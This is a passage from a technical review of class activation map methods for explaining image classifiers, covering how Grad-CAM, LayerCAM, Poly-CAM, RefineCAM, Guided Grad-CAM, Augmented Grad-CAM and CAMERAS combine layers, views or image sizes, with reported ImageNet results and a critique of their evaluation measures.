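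Their experiments also suggest that overlap with the object's outline can be a misleading measure of such maps. On a variant of ResNet-34 that ends in one linear layer without pooling, Grad-CAM's maps had a mean IoU of 31.8% with the true object masks and HiResCAM's had 29.1%, although only HiResCAM provably matches the network's calculation. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM scored higher because its enlarged highlights happen to cover more of the object.

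LayerCAM typically runs on the last layer before each drop in resolution. In VGG, a max-pool follows that layer, so at most about a quarter of the cells in each channel have a nonzero gradient. This may well explain why Cai and Abhayaratne find LayerCAM's regions discontinuous, with several separate peaks on one object. They suspect that max-pooling causes similar noise in their own gradient maps from VGG16.

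### Relevance in place of gradients

Averaging over positions may not be the main reason for Grad-CAM's failure. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, blame the gradients themselves. In the third of ResNet-50's four stages, Grad-CAM's channel weights were noisy and fairly flat, so they hardly picked out any channel. Relevance-CAM keeps one weight per channel but gets it from layer-wise relevance propagation, by adding up the channel's relevance over all positions:

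$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k$$

Ordinary relevance propagation with positive contributions does not distinguish well between classes in the same picture. Lee and colleagues therefore start the backward pass with the score $z_t$ for the target class and $-z_t/(N-1)$ for each of the other $N-1$ classes. Features that support all classes about equally then largely cancel out.

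The maps were compared with the objects' bounding boxes on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Score-CAM, also in the table, uses no gradients. It multiplies the photograph by each enlarged feature map and takes the resulting class probability as that channel's weight.

| ResNet-50 grid | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, Score-CAM | IoU, Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
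| 28×28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 14×14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 7×7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods use a single weight per channel, yet Relevance-CAM gets only slightly worse in layers closer to the input. The fence example therefore explains only part of Grad-CAM's decline, and badly estimated weights seem to account for much of it.

Still, none of the finer maps scores better than the 7×7 map, even with 64 times as many cells. This may be partly due to the measure, because a map that follows an animal's outline leaves the corners of the animal's bounding box empty.

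Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, which kept the highest-scoring half of each map's pixels visible and measured the Average Drop. Every map uncovered the same area, so broad maps had no advantage. On ResNet-50's 28×28 grid, the drop was 39% for Relevance-CAM and 75% for Grad-CAM, compared with 22% and 23% on the last layer. On the 28×28 grid of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the drops were worse, at 72% and 85%. Better weights can't help much if the early channels aren't specific to the class, which appears to be the case in VGG.

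### Ways of joining layers

Maps from late layers are better at marking the right region, and maps from early layers are finer, so most methods combine them. Suppose a row of the enlarged late map has the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the same row of the early map has 0.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late map, enlarged | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
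| Early map | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Maximum (LayerCAM, Zoom-CAM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Late map × early map relative to its local average (Poly-CAM) | 0.46 | 1.23 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Product (RefineCAM) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The strong early response at position 4 could come from the fence or from a small lesion whose signal disappeared before the last layer. Either way, the maximum keeps the response and the product removes it. These two numbers alone aren't enough to tell the cases apart.

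LayerCAM takes the maximum. Maps from early layers tend to have low values, so it first rescales them:

$$\hat{M} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\gamma M}{\max M}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a common setting, a cell at 20% of the maximum rises to 0.38, while the strongest cell gets 0.96. This lifts weak responses relative to strong ones, whether or not they belong to the object. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) warn that the way LayerCAM combines layers can amplify responses unrelated to the target class. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) instead adds the layers' maps, after trying to remove the noise by cutting off the gradients at a percentile of their positive values.

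In *Zoom-CAM*, Shi, Khademi and colleagues (2020) in effect used the HiResCAM product on all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They scaled each map to between 0 and 1, then took the maximum across layers. Scaling gives the strongest cell in every layer's map a value of 1, even when the map is mostly noise.

Zoom-CAM's box localisation error on ImageNet was 59.1%, compared with 62.0% for Grad-CAM. Both figures include the 31.9% of photographs that the network misclassified. Among the photographs it classified correctly, the box was wrong for about 40% with Zoom-CAM and 44% with Grad-CAM. Shi and colleagues set the threshold, which affects the size of the box, at 25% of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM.

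The finer grid may not account for much of this gain. Adding layers consistently reduced the error, but the benefit was clearest when Shi and colleagues combined the last two, which both have 14×14 cells in VGG-16. Among single layers, the last one localised best.

LayerCAM probably did better than Zoom-CAM. Cai and Abhayaratne report a localisation accuracy of 51.7% for their own method, 4.5 points above LayerCAM, so LayerCAM's error is about 53%. That is six points lower than Zoom-CAM's error, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

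### Poly-CAM and the value of each extra layer

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, start from the last layer's map and refine it one layer at a time. Let $C_l$ be the ordinary CAM-style map of layer $l$ and let $U$ stand for enlargement to that layer's grid. Then

$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(C_l) \odot U(P_{l+1})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. LNorm divides each value by the average of its block, usually 2×2 cells. A block with the values 1, 3, 0 and 4 has an average of 2 and becomes 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 2. A block with values a tenth as large becomes exactly the same. The early layer therefore can't make one part of the picture brighter than another. It only decides how a late cell's value is shared among the smaller cells inside it. When Englebert and colleagues left LNorm out, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks,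 and sometimes marked objects of other classes.

Poly-CAM sets its channel weights by masking parts of the photograph and measuring the class probability, without using gradients. One version measures the probability when only the part marked by a channel is visible, another measures how far the probability falls when that part is hidden, and a third combines the two. The five VGG16 layers it uses have 1,472 channels in total, so the combined version needs about 2,900 passes through the network for one photograph, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

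Englebert and colleagues scored the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 difference | ResNet50 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, combined | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

LayerCAM improves on Grad-CAM only in deletion on VGG16, a measure that rewards scattered pixels, and not at all on ResNet50. Poly-CAM is more convincing because it improves both insertion and deletion. But RISE, which produces smooth maps, does as well as Poly-CAM on ResNet50, so a score of 0.39 doesn't prove that a map has meaningful fine detail.

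The appendix of the Poly-CAM paper is more informative than the main comparison. It gives the difference between insertion and deletion for the combined weights, both for each layer alone and for Poly-CAM stopped at that layer.

| VGG16 grid | Alone | Joined | ResNet50 grid | Alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 7×7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 28×28 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 14×14 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
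| 56×56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 28×28 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 112×112 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 56×56 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 224×224 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 112×112 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

On VGG16, the 28×28 grid gives most of the benefit. The next three layers together multiply the number of cells by 64 but add only 0.01. This fits the estimate from FORGrad, whose best filter kept about as much detail as a grid of 15×15 to 31×31 cells.

The ResNet50 columns give less support for joining layers. The 14×14 grid alone scores 0.39, the same as the complete map built from five layers. By this measure, going back one stage is enough for a ResNet50. The two maps still differ, with the joined one better on insertion (0.67 against 0.65) and the single layer better on deletion (0.26 against 0.28). The test also can't detect the finest detail, because each step changes 224 pixels, about the area of a square 15 pixels wide.

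### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, from the same 2026 paper as the ARCC measure, is simpler than Poly-CAM and works with any CAM-style method. The user computes the method's map at a chosen layer and at the selected layers after it, enlarges all of them to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$R^c_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} U\big(L^c_{l'}\big)$$

The result is then rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the product to a logical "and", because a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every layer's map. In *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), Wei, Wang and colleagues had already multiplied shallow and deep feature maps to filter out the background, as the first step of a trained localisation model.

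The table shows the average ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after refinement. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that averages the slopes with unequal weights, and ShapleyCAM takes its channel weights from game theory. Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer that begins with small patches and merges neighbouring ones between stages, so, like a convolutional network, it has a series of increasingly coarse grids.

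| Method, at the shallowest layer | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

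Refinement raised the average score in 13 of the 20 cases. Scores vary widely between photographs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.40. For Grad-CAM++, refinement raised the score from 0.37 ± 0.29 to 0.51 ± 0.31 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 ± 0.22 to 0.07 ± 0.18 on Swin-Tiny. With 1,000 photographs, the averages are accurate to about 0.01, so both changes are unlikely to be chance, but a change of 0.01, as for LayerCAM on VGG11, is too small to be meaningful. Even the gain on ResNet18 is only about half the standard deviation between photographs.

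LayerCAM gains the least on ResNet18, which makes sense because the gradients it uses at each position have already passed back through the later layers. The maps from those layers therefore have less to add.

On Swin-Tiny, every method gets worse except Score-CAM, the only one of the five that doesn't use gradients. This suggests that the gradient-based maps from Swin's later stages are poor, and one poor map is enough to spoil the product. Guided Grad-CAM gets worse on all four networks, probably for a different reason. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level Guided Backpropagation map, so the product over several layers contains the same speckled map several times.

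The biggest gap in this evidence is that the table has no comparison with the ordinary map from the last layer, which is what most people would use otherwise. All the CAM-style methods in the table run on the shallowest layer, where they are known to do badly. The gains therefore show that late maps can improve an early one, but not that the improved map is better than the last-layer map.

ARCC may also overstate the gain, because it gives higher scores to maps with a lower average value. Multiplying similar maps together, like squaring a single map, lowers the average without adding information.

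An experiment by Domeniconi and colleagues makes this effect visible. On 100 photographs, they replaced the product with the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ maps. The average ARCC for Grad-CAM++ was 0.57 with the geometric mean and 0.63 with the product, and for LayerCAM it was 0.70 and 0.74. They suggest that the product is the better noise filter. But taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both maps have exactly the same ROAD score, and the whole difference must come from the two other parts of ARCC. (The absolute values are also hard to square with the main table, where refined Grad-CAM++ averages 0.38 over the four networks.)

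Multiplying maps can't restore what the late map missed, a limit that Domeniconi and colleagues state. If a red dot in the retina doesn't register in the last layer, RefineCAM leaves it dark, however clearly an early layer shows it. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a study of diabetic eye disease, uses LayerCAM on retinal photographs. LayerCAM takes the maximum across maps, which could preserve such a dot, along with any early response that isn't a lesion.

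*Fusion-CAM* (2026) calls element-wise multiplication naive and weights each pixel by how well two maps agree, but it combines maps from different methods rather than different layers. Sahar and colleagues' ADAPT-CAM (2026) combines position-wise slopes with a measure of local contrast. It runs on the last convolutional layer, so its grid is as coarse as Grad-CAM's.

### Edges or evidence?

Poly-CAM and RefineCAM take the rough location from late layers and the detail from early ones. Early channels respond to edges and textures in any object. A crisp outline in the map may therefore show where the photograph has edges, rather than which edges the class score depends on. Eshghi and colleagues similarly say in their review that high-resolution methods in general may be better for labelling pixels but "less clearly tied to the model's causal mechanism".

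Cai and Abhayaratne's Region-CAM adds up the positive slopes over all channels at each position and over several layers. It then clusters positions with similar early features and gives each position its cluster's average value. On the training images of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with object masks, it raised the mean IoU from CAM's 46.5% to 60.1%. Cai and Abhayaratne write that the cluster boundaries don't depend on the object and are the same for every class. So however well the outlines fit, they aren't evidence about any particular class score. This is acceptable for producing segmentation training labels, which is the method's purpose, but it would mislead someone who read the map as an explanation.

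The other methods weight early channels by class, so the detail in their maps could reflect the network's decision. Lee and colleagues argue that it does. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even in ResNet-50's first stage. Relevance affects only the channel weights, so if all the early channels responded to edges in general, no choice of weights could have separated the animals. The argument is sound, but a zebra is an unusually easy case because an early filter can detect the texture of its stripes.

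Lee and colleagues give another, less reassuring example, a photograph of a magpie on a perch. The maps from the last two stages mark only the bird. The second-stage map begins to include the perch, and the first-stage map marks both very clearly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network associates magpies with branches, but it is at least as likely that the first-stage map marks both because both have strong edges.

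Englebert and colleagues used the randomisation test to check that Poly-CAM doesn't simply detect edges. Poly-CAM passed, because its maps lost their connection to the class soon after the randomisation began at the output. But randomising the output layer also changes the late map, and that change alone would alter the result. The test therefore provides little evidence about the detail inside a late cell.

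LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM are better suited to early layers because they weight each cell by its gradient, which depends on the class and on everything the later layers do with that cell. However, gradients also make the maps speckled.

A direct test would replace the early map with one that ignores the class, such as the plain sum of the layer's feature maps, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. If Poly-CAM or RefineCAM scored just as well, the class-specific weighting of the early layer would be contributing nothing. Neither paper reports this comparison. The coloured shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues built would suit this test well because the correct pixels are known, but they published RefineCAM's scores only for ImageNet photographs.

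## Combining a coarse map with pixel gradients or with other views of the image

Poly-CAM and RefineCAM take their fine detail from early layers. Other methods take it from pixel gradients, or from running the network again on shifted, rotated or enlarged copies of the image. The oldest of these is Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed together with Grad-CAM.

### Guided Grad-CAM

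Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map $L^c$ to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, written $U$, and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map $B^c$:

$$G^c = U(L^c) \odot B^c$$

Suppose a row of four pixels has two on a cat and two on a dog, with strong edges at the first and third. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both classes, so one row of values can represent both.

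| | Pixel 1 (cat) | Pixel 2 (cat) | Pixel 3 (dog) | Pixel 4 (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, either class | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM, "tiger cat" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Product, "tiger cat" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM, "boxer" | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Product, "boxer" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The two products differ only because the Grad-CAM rows differ. The sharp contrast between pixels 1 and 2 comes almost entirely from Guided Backpropagation. In the "tiger cat" product, pixel 3, on the dog's edge, is still twice as bright as pixel 2, on the cat, because the coarse map fades gradually.

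Like RefineCAM, Guided Grad-CAM can't restore what the coarse map misses. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that a 14×14 grid is too coarse for thin shapes such as bicycles, which Grad-CAM failed to highlight in one of their examples. Small objects aren't always lost, though, as Guided Grad-CAM correctly marks a tiny torch in another example.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried computing Grad-CAM's channel weights with the Guided Backpropagation rule. The box error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the maps became less class-discriminative. Most ImageNet photographs show only one class, so weaker class discrimination hardly raises the box error.

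### What people could recognise

To test whether the product distinguishes between classes, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with exactly two labelled categories, such as a horse and a person. They made a map for one of the two and asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which category it showed. Each of the 90 image-category pairs received nine ratings.

| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
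| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Deconvnet × Grad-CAM | 60.37% |

Selvaraju and colleagues offered only the two categories in the photograph as answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Guided Backpropagation scored below that, and Guided Grad-CAM scored only 11 points above it.

A map that contains no information about the class can score below 50% if workers name the most prominent object. Each photograph came with a map for only one of its categories, and that may more often have been the less prominent one. The 44% score could also be due to chance. If the nine workers who rated a map tended to agree, the study had closer to 90 independent answers than 810, and 44% is only about one standard error below 50%. The 16.79-point improvement is harder to explain by chance.

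The study did not test Grad-CAM alone or the photograph multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. It therefore shows that a coarse map makes Guided Backpropagation more class-discriminative, but not whether Guided Backpropagation adds anything to the coarse map.

In a second study, workers rated which of two networks seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. They compared maps from AlexNet with maps from the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Most of the preference therefore appeared even without class information, perhaps simply because VGG-16's maps look neater.

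### Does the fine factor add evidence?

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested how well the product, Guided Grad-CAM, matches the effect of covering patches of the image. They divided each of 2,510 photographs into an 8×8 grid, covered one square at a time and recorded how far VGG-16's class score fell. They then summed the map's absolute values in each square and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in score. The correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, clearly above Guided Backpropagation's 0.168 but only slightly above Grad-CAM's 0.254. The test can't measure detail finer than one square, which is 28 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

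The best argument for the fine factor, Guided Backpropagation, is that it shows more than the photograph's edges. It passes gradients back only through ReLUs that the photograph activated, so texture that no filter responded to should stay dark. Where Grad-CAM shows that a region supports "tiger cat", the lines inside that region are reasonable candidates for the evidence.

The details that Guided Grad-CAM highlights may not be the ones the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that it highlights the cat's stripes, which matter for telling a tiger cat from other cats. But if a user asks for "Egyptian cat" on the same photograph, Grad-CAM will probably highlight the same body and Guided Backpropagation the same stripes, so the stripes would appear as evidence for both breeds. Blurring the stripes and recording the two class scores would be a better test of whether the network used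 them.

More recent scores don't settle the matter either. In the ARCC tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, Guided Grad-CAM without refinement scored higher than Integrated Gradients on three of the four networks (0.51 against 0.33 on ResNet18, for example) and about the same on VGG11. But its coarse factor came from the shallowest stage, and they did not score Guided Backpropagation alone. Swin and ConvNeXt also use a smooth function in place of ReLU, so on these networks the Guided Backpropagation rule changes nothing and the fine factor is presumably the plain gradient.

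Here too, a useful control would be to replace the Guided Backpropagation map with an edge drawing that doesn't use the network.

### Sampling between the cells

Shifted copies of the photograph give extra detail without pixel gradients. ResNet-50's cells sample the photograph every 32 pixels. If the photograph is shifted 16 pixels to the left, the same cells sample points halfway between the old ones. Four copies (unshifted, shifted horizontally, shifted vertically and shifted both ways) give 196 values 16 pixels apart instead of 49 values 32 pixels apart.

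A value for every pixel would take 32 × 32 = 1,024 copies. For the feature maps, dilation gives the same interleaved values in a single pass, apart from border effects.

The samples are closer together, but each still covers as wide an area as before. Suppose the evidence along a row, in steps of half a cell, is 0, 0, 6, 2, 0, 0, and each cell averages two neighbouring values. The table shows the values in the original map and in a copy shifted by half a cell, and three ways of merging them.

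| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True evidence | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original map | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted map, moved back | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum of the two | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Solving for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average puts the peak in the right place but spreads it out. Solving the equations recovers the row exactly. If the first two values are 0, the third must be 2·3 − 0 = 6 for the shifted cell to average 3, the fourth must be 2·4 − 6 = 2, and so on.

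The exact solution is sensitive to small errors. If the shifted map contained 3.5 instead of 3, the same steps would give 0, 0, 7, 1, 1, −1. An error of 0.5 in one cell causes an error of 1 in every value after it, with alternating signs. Real maps contain many such errors because a network doesn't respond to a shifted photograph exactly as it does to the original.

### Augmented Grad-CAM

Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, handle this by looking for a fine map that fits many coarse maps approximately and is also fairly simple. They rotate and shift the photograph at random and compute a Grad-CAM map $g_l$ for each copy $l$. They assume that every $g_l$ is a reduced version of the same unknown fine map $h$, after the same rotation and shift $T_l$. If $D$ is the step that reduces a fine map to the coarse grid, they solve

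$$\min_h\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert D\,T_l\,h - g_l \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h \rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures how badly $h$ fits the coarse maps. TV is total variation (the summed differences between neighbouring pixels), and the last term keeps the solution stable. In the example above, the true row has a total variation of 12 and the faulty one 15, so the true row gets the smaller penalty.

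Total variation also allows sharp edges, because a rise from 0 to 6 adds the same amount to the penalty whether it happens in one step or six. A crisp outline in the result may therefore come partly from the penalty as well as from the coarse maps. Morbidelli and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by hand so that the maps of five images looked good.

They tested the method on VGG-16 with 100 maps per photograph, one from the original and 99 from copies rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels. The table shows the box localisation error on ImageNet. For the top-5 error, any of the network's five highest-scoring classes may count.

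| Map | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original photograph | 59.08% | 49.74% |
| Average of 100 enlarged maps | 59.64% | 50.25% |
| Maximum of 100 enlarged maps | 58.17% | 48.59% |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | 57.25% | 47.47% |

Augmented Grad-CAM lowers the top-1 error by 1.83 percentage points, and simply taking the maximum lowers it by half as much. All four methods draw the box using a threshold of 15% of the map's maximum value. A higher threshold might have suited averaging better, because averaging spreads the highlighted area.

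The weakest part of the method is the assumption that one fine map lies behind all the copies. Morbidelli and colleagues argue that the coarse maps are informative because the network is not perfectly invariant to rotations and shifts. The maps can differ because their cells sample different points of the same evidence, which the equation describes. But the network may also use different evidence when the dog is tilted by 30 degrees. The equation has no term for that, so in this case the solution blends several explanations into one.

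Shifts alone can also cause this, since even a small shift sometimes changes the predicted class. Augmented Grad-CAM uses all 100 maps, regardless of which class the network predicts for each copy.

Rotation is less of a concern for round objects with no natural top. Morbidelli and colleagues also applied the method to maps of defects on silicon wafers, using a small network that sorts the defect patterns into 13 classes. The images are 128×128 pixels and the Grad-CAM maps are 12×12 cells. They rotated the copies of each image by angles spanning the full circle. On a wafer with both a scratch and a fingerprint, plain Grad-CAM for "scratch" mostly highlighted the fingerprint, while the merged map highlighted the scratch.

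The merged map looks better, but it may not explain that one classification better. The network ends in fully connected layers, where Grad-CAM can highlight cells that don't matter, so the merging may have corrected a fault in Grad-CAM. But the fingerprint may also have really raised the "scratch" score at the original angle, and an engineer who wants to know why the network misjudged this wafer would need to see that.

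The same idea works with other CAM-style methods. According to Eshghi and colleagues, Augmented Score-CAM had a higher IoU and a lower Average Drop than Score-CAM, and people preferred its maps. They also warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if the map is only weakly tied to the class.

### Enlarging the photograph

A simpler way to get more cells is to give the network a larger image. With a 448×448-pixel input, ResNet-50's final feature map has 14×14 cells instead of 7×7. The weights don't need to change, because global average pooling accepts a grid of any size. If the original photograph is large enough, the network also receives detail that shrinking it to 224 pixels would have removed.

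The drawback is that everything in the picture is now twice as large, while the receptive fields are still the same width in pixels. A filter that learned to respond to cat faces about 60 pixels wide may respond weakly to one 120 pixels wide. Training usually includes randomly scaled crops, which give the network limited tolerance for changes in size.

Enlarging an image can even change the predicted class. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows two unaltered photographs whose predictions changed after a super-resolution network enlarged them, one from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right. Such changes occurred mainly when the classifier's confidence was low, which is often when people want an explanation.

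### Several sizes at once

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, combine several enlargements. They enlarge the photograph in about seven steps to roughly 1,000×1,000 pixels. At each size they take the last layer's feature maps and gradients and resize both to the size of the original photograph. They average the feature maps and the gradients separately over all sizes, which gives $\bar{A}_k$ and $\bar{W}_k$ for each channel, and multiply them position by position:

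$$\Psi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar{W}_k \odot \bar{A}_k\Big)$$

Jalwana and colleagues emphasise that this keeps the differences between gradients at different positions, which Grad-CAM averages away. On a ResNet there are no such differences to keep, so $\bar{W}_k$ is constant over the image and proportional to $w^c_k$. Before the ReLU, and with the gradient of the score before softmax, the sum is therefore proportional to

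$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U\big(M^c_t\big)$$

where $M^c_t$ is the ordinary CAM map at size $t$ and $T$ is the number of sizes. On a ResNet, CAMERAS simply averages enlarged CAM maps. All its extra detail comes from the larger inputs, the largest of which gives about 32×32 cells, or one for every 7 pixels of the original photograph.

Jalwana and colleagues report that CAMERAS makes up to 27.5% fewer errors in the pointing game than earlier methods. The pointing game depends only on the peak of the map, so this result is stronger evidence of better placement than of finer detail. CAMERAS also passed the randomisation test. Jalwana and colleagues argue that the map stays faithful because everything in it comes from the network, apart from bilinear interpolation.

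This is an advantage over methods that take outlines from the photograph. However, much of the detail comes from the network's response to images 4.5 times as wide as those it normally classifies. An object that fills the photograph would be about 1,000 pixels wide at the largest size, more than twice the width of ResNet-50's receptive field, so no cell could respond to all of it. The map's finest detail may therefore reflect textures and small parts more than overall shape.

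CAMERAS skips any image size at which the predicted class changes. This removes the worst cases, but the network can still predict "tiger cat" from the face at one size and from the stripes at another.

### Crops

Cropping gives the same cell spacing as enlarging the whole image, without a larger network input. Cutting a 224-pixel-wide photograph into quarters and enlarging each from 112 to 224 pixels gives four 7×7 maps, which together form a 14×14 grid. Cropping also works for networks like the original VGG, whose fully connected layers need an input of fixed size.

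Cropping removes context. In a 448-pixel image, cells near the middle respond to what lies on both sides, but a crop ends at its border, so a crop that contains only a paw may not be recognisable as a cat. Dividing each crop's map by its own maximum causes another problem, because a patch of empty sky then gets the same peak of 1 as the cat's head. The maps therefore need weights when they are joined. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) describes a method by Tursun and colleagues that fuses maps from patches of several sizes and positions, using channel weights and spatially weighted averages.

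### Cost, and which prediction the map explains

The table compares the methods on a ResNet with a 224-pixel photograph, except for the Augmented Grad-CAM row, which follows the VGG-16 experiment. It gives the computation for each method as the number of pixels processed, relative to one ordinary pass. The figure for CAMERAS assumes seven evenly spaced image sizes from 224 to 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Images | Relative cost | What the map explains |
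|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | the original prediction |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, plus a second backward pass | the original prediction, with detail that is hardly class-specific |
| Four shifted copies | 4 | 4 | four predictions on nearly the same image |
| One 448-pixel image | 1 | 4 | the prediction for the enlarged image |
| Four enlarged quarters | 4 | 4 | four predictions on parts of the image |
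| CAMERAS | about 7 | about 60 | an average over sizes with the same predicted class |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | 100 | 100, plus solving for the fine map | a blend over rotated and shifted copies |

Four shifted copies and one 448-pixel image require the same amount of computation and give the same spacing. The shifted copies keep objects at their original size, so they are safer for explaining the original prediction, provided that the predicted class stays the same in all four.

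A user can check any merged map by averaging it back to the original 7×7 grid and comparing it with the ordinary CAM, after scaling both the same way. A large difference means that the other views have changed the explanation as well as refining it. Agreement is weaker evidence because it confirms only the rough location, not the detail inside each cell.

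## Changing the backbone to keep a finer grid

Another way to get more cells is to change the classifier, as Zhou and colleagues did in the GoogLeNet comparison mentioned earlier. They removed the last max-pool that shrinks the grid and every layer after it, then added a 3×3 convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer. They trained the modified network further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. They modified VGG and AlexNet in a similar way.

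| Network | Grid | Classification error | Localisation error | Wrong boxes among correctly classified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, original | 7×7 | 31.9% | 60.09% | 41% |
| GoogLeNet, modified | 14×14 | 35.0% | 56.40% | 33% |
| VGG, modified | 14×14 | 33.4% | 57.20% | 36% |
| AlexNet, modified | 13×13 | 51.1% | 67.19% | 33% |

The last column follows from the two before it because the localisation error includes all misclassified photographs. The modified GoogLeNet misclassified more photographs than the original, so its boxes improved more than the change in its localisation error indicates.

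The three modified networks have similar shares of wrong boxes despite very different accuracy, which fits the idea that the grid matters. But AlexNet classifies only the easier photographs correctly, and these may also be easier to localise. The two GoogLeNets also differ in more than their grids. The modified one had extra training, and its last layer comes earlier, so it may respond to smaller regions. When Zhou and colleagues used global max-pooling instead of average pooling, the localisation error rose from 56.40% to 57.78%. A change unrelated to the grid can therefore have an effect more than a third as large as the one they attribute to the grid.

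### Why deleting a stride is not enough

Keeping every layer and setting the late strides to 1 would be simpler. In ResNet-50, the last two stages each begin with a stride of 2. Setting both to 1 gives a final grid of 28×28 cells, 8 pixels apart instead of 32.

The trouble is that the later filters then cover less of the photograph. Suppose a 3×3 filter in the last stage has learned to respond to an ear on its left and a nose on its right, 64 pixels apart. With cells only 8 pixels apart, its outer weights are 16 pixels apart, and all three columns of the filter see nearly the same spot. By the recursion given earlier, the last layer's receptive field shrinks from 427 to 235 pixels. (Yu and colleagues describe the loss as a factor of four, which is true of the last filters but not of the whole field.)

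Dilation solves this by spacing out the weights. If $y$ is a row of input values and $w$ a filter, a dilated convolution with rate $r$ computes

$$z_i = \sum_k w_k\, y_{i+rk}$$

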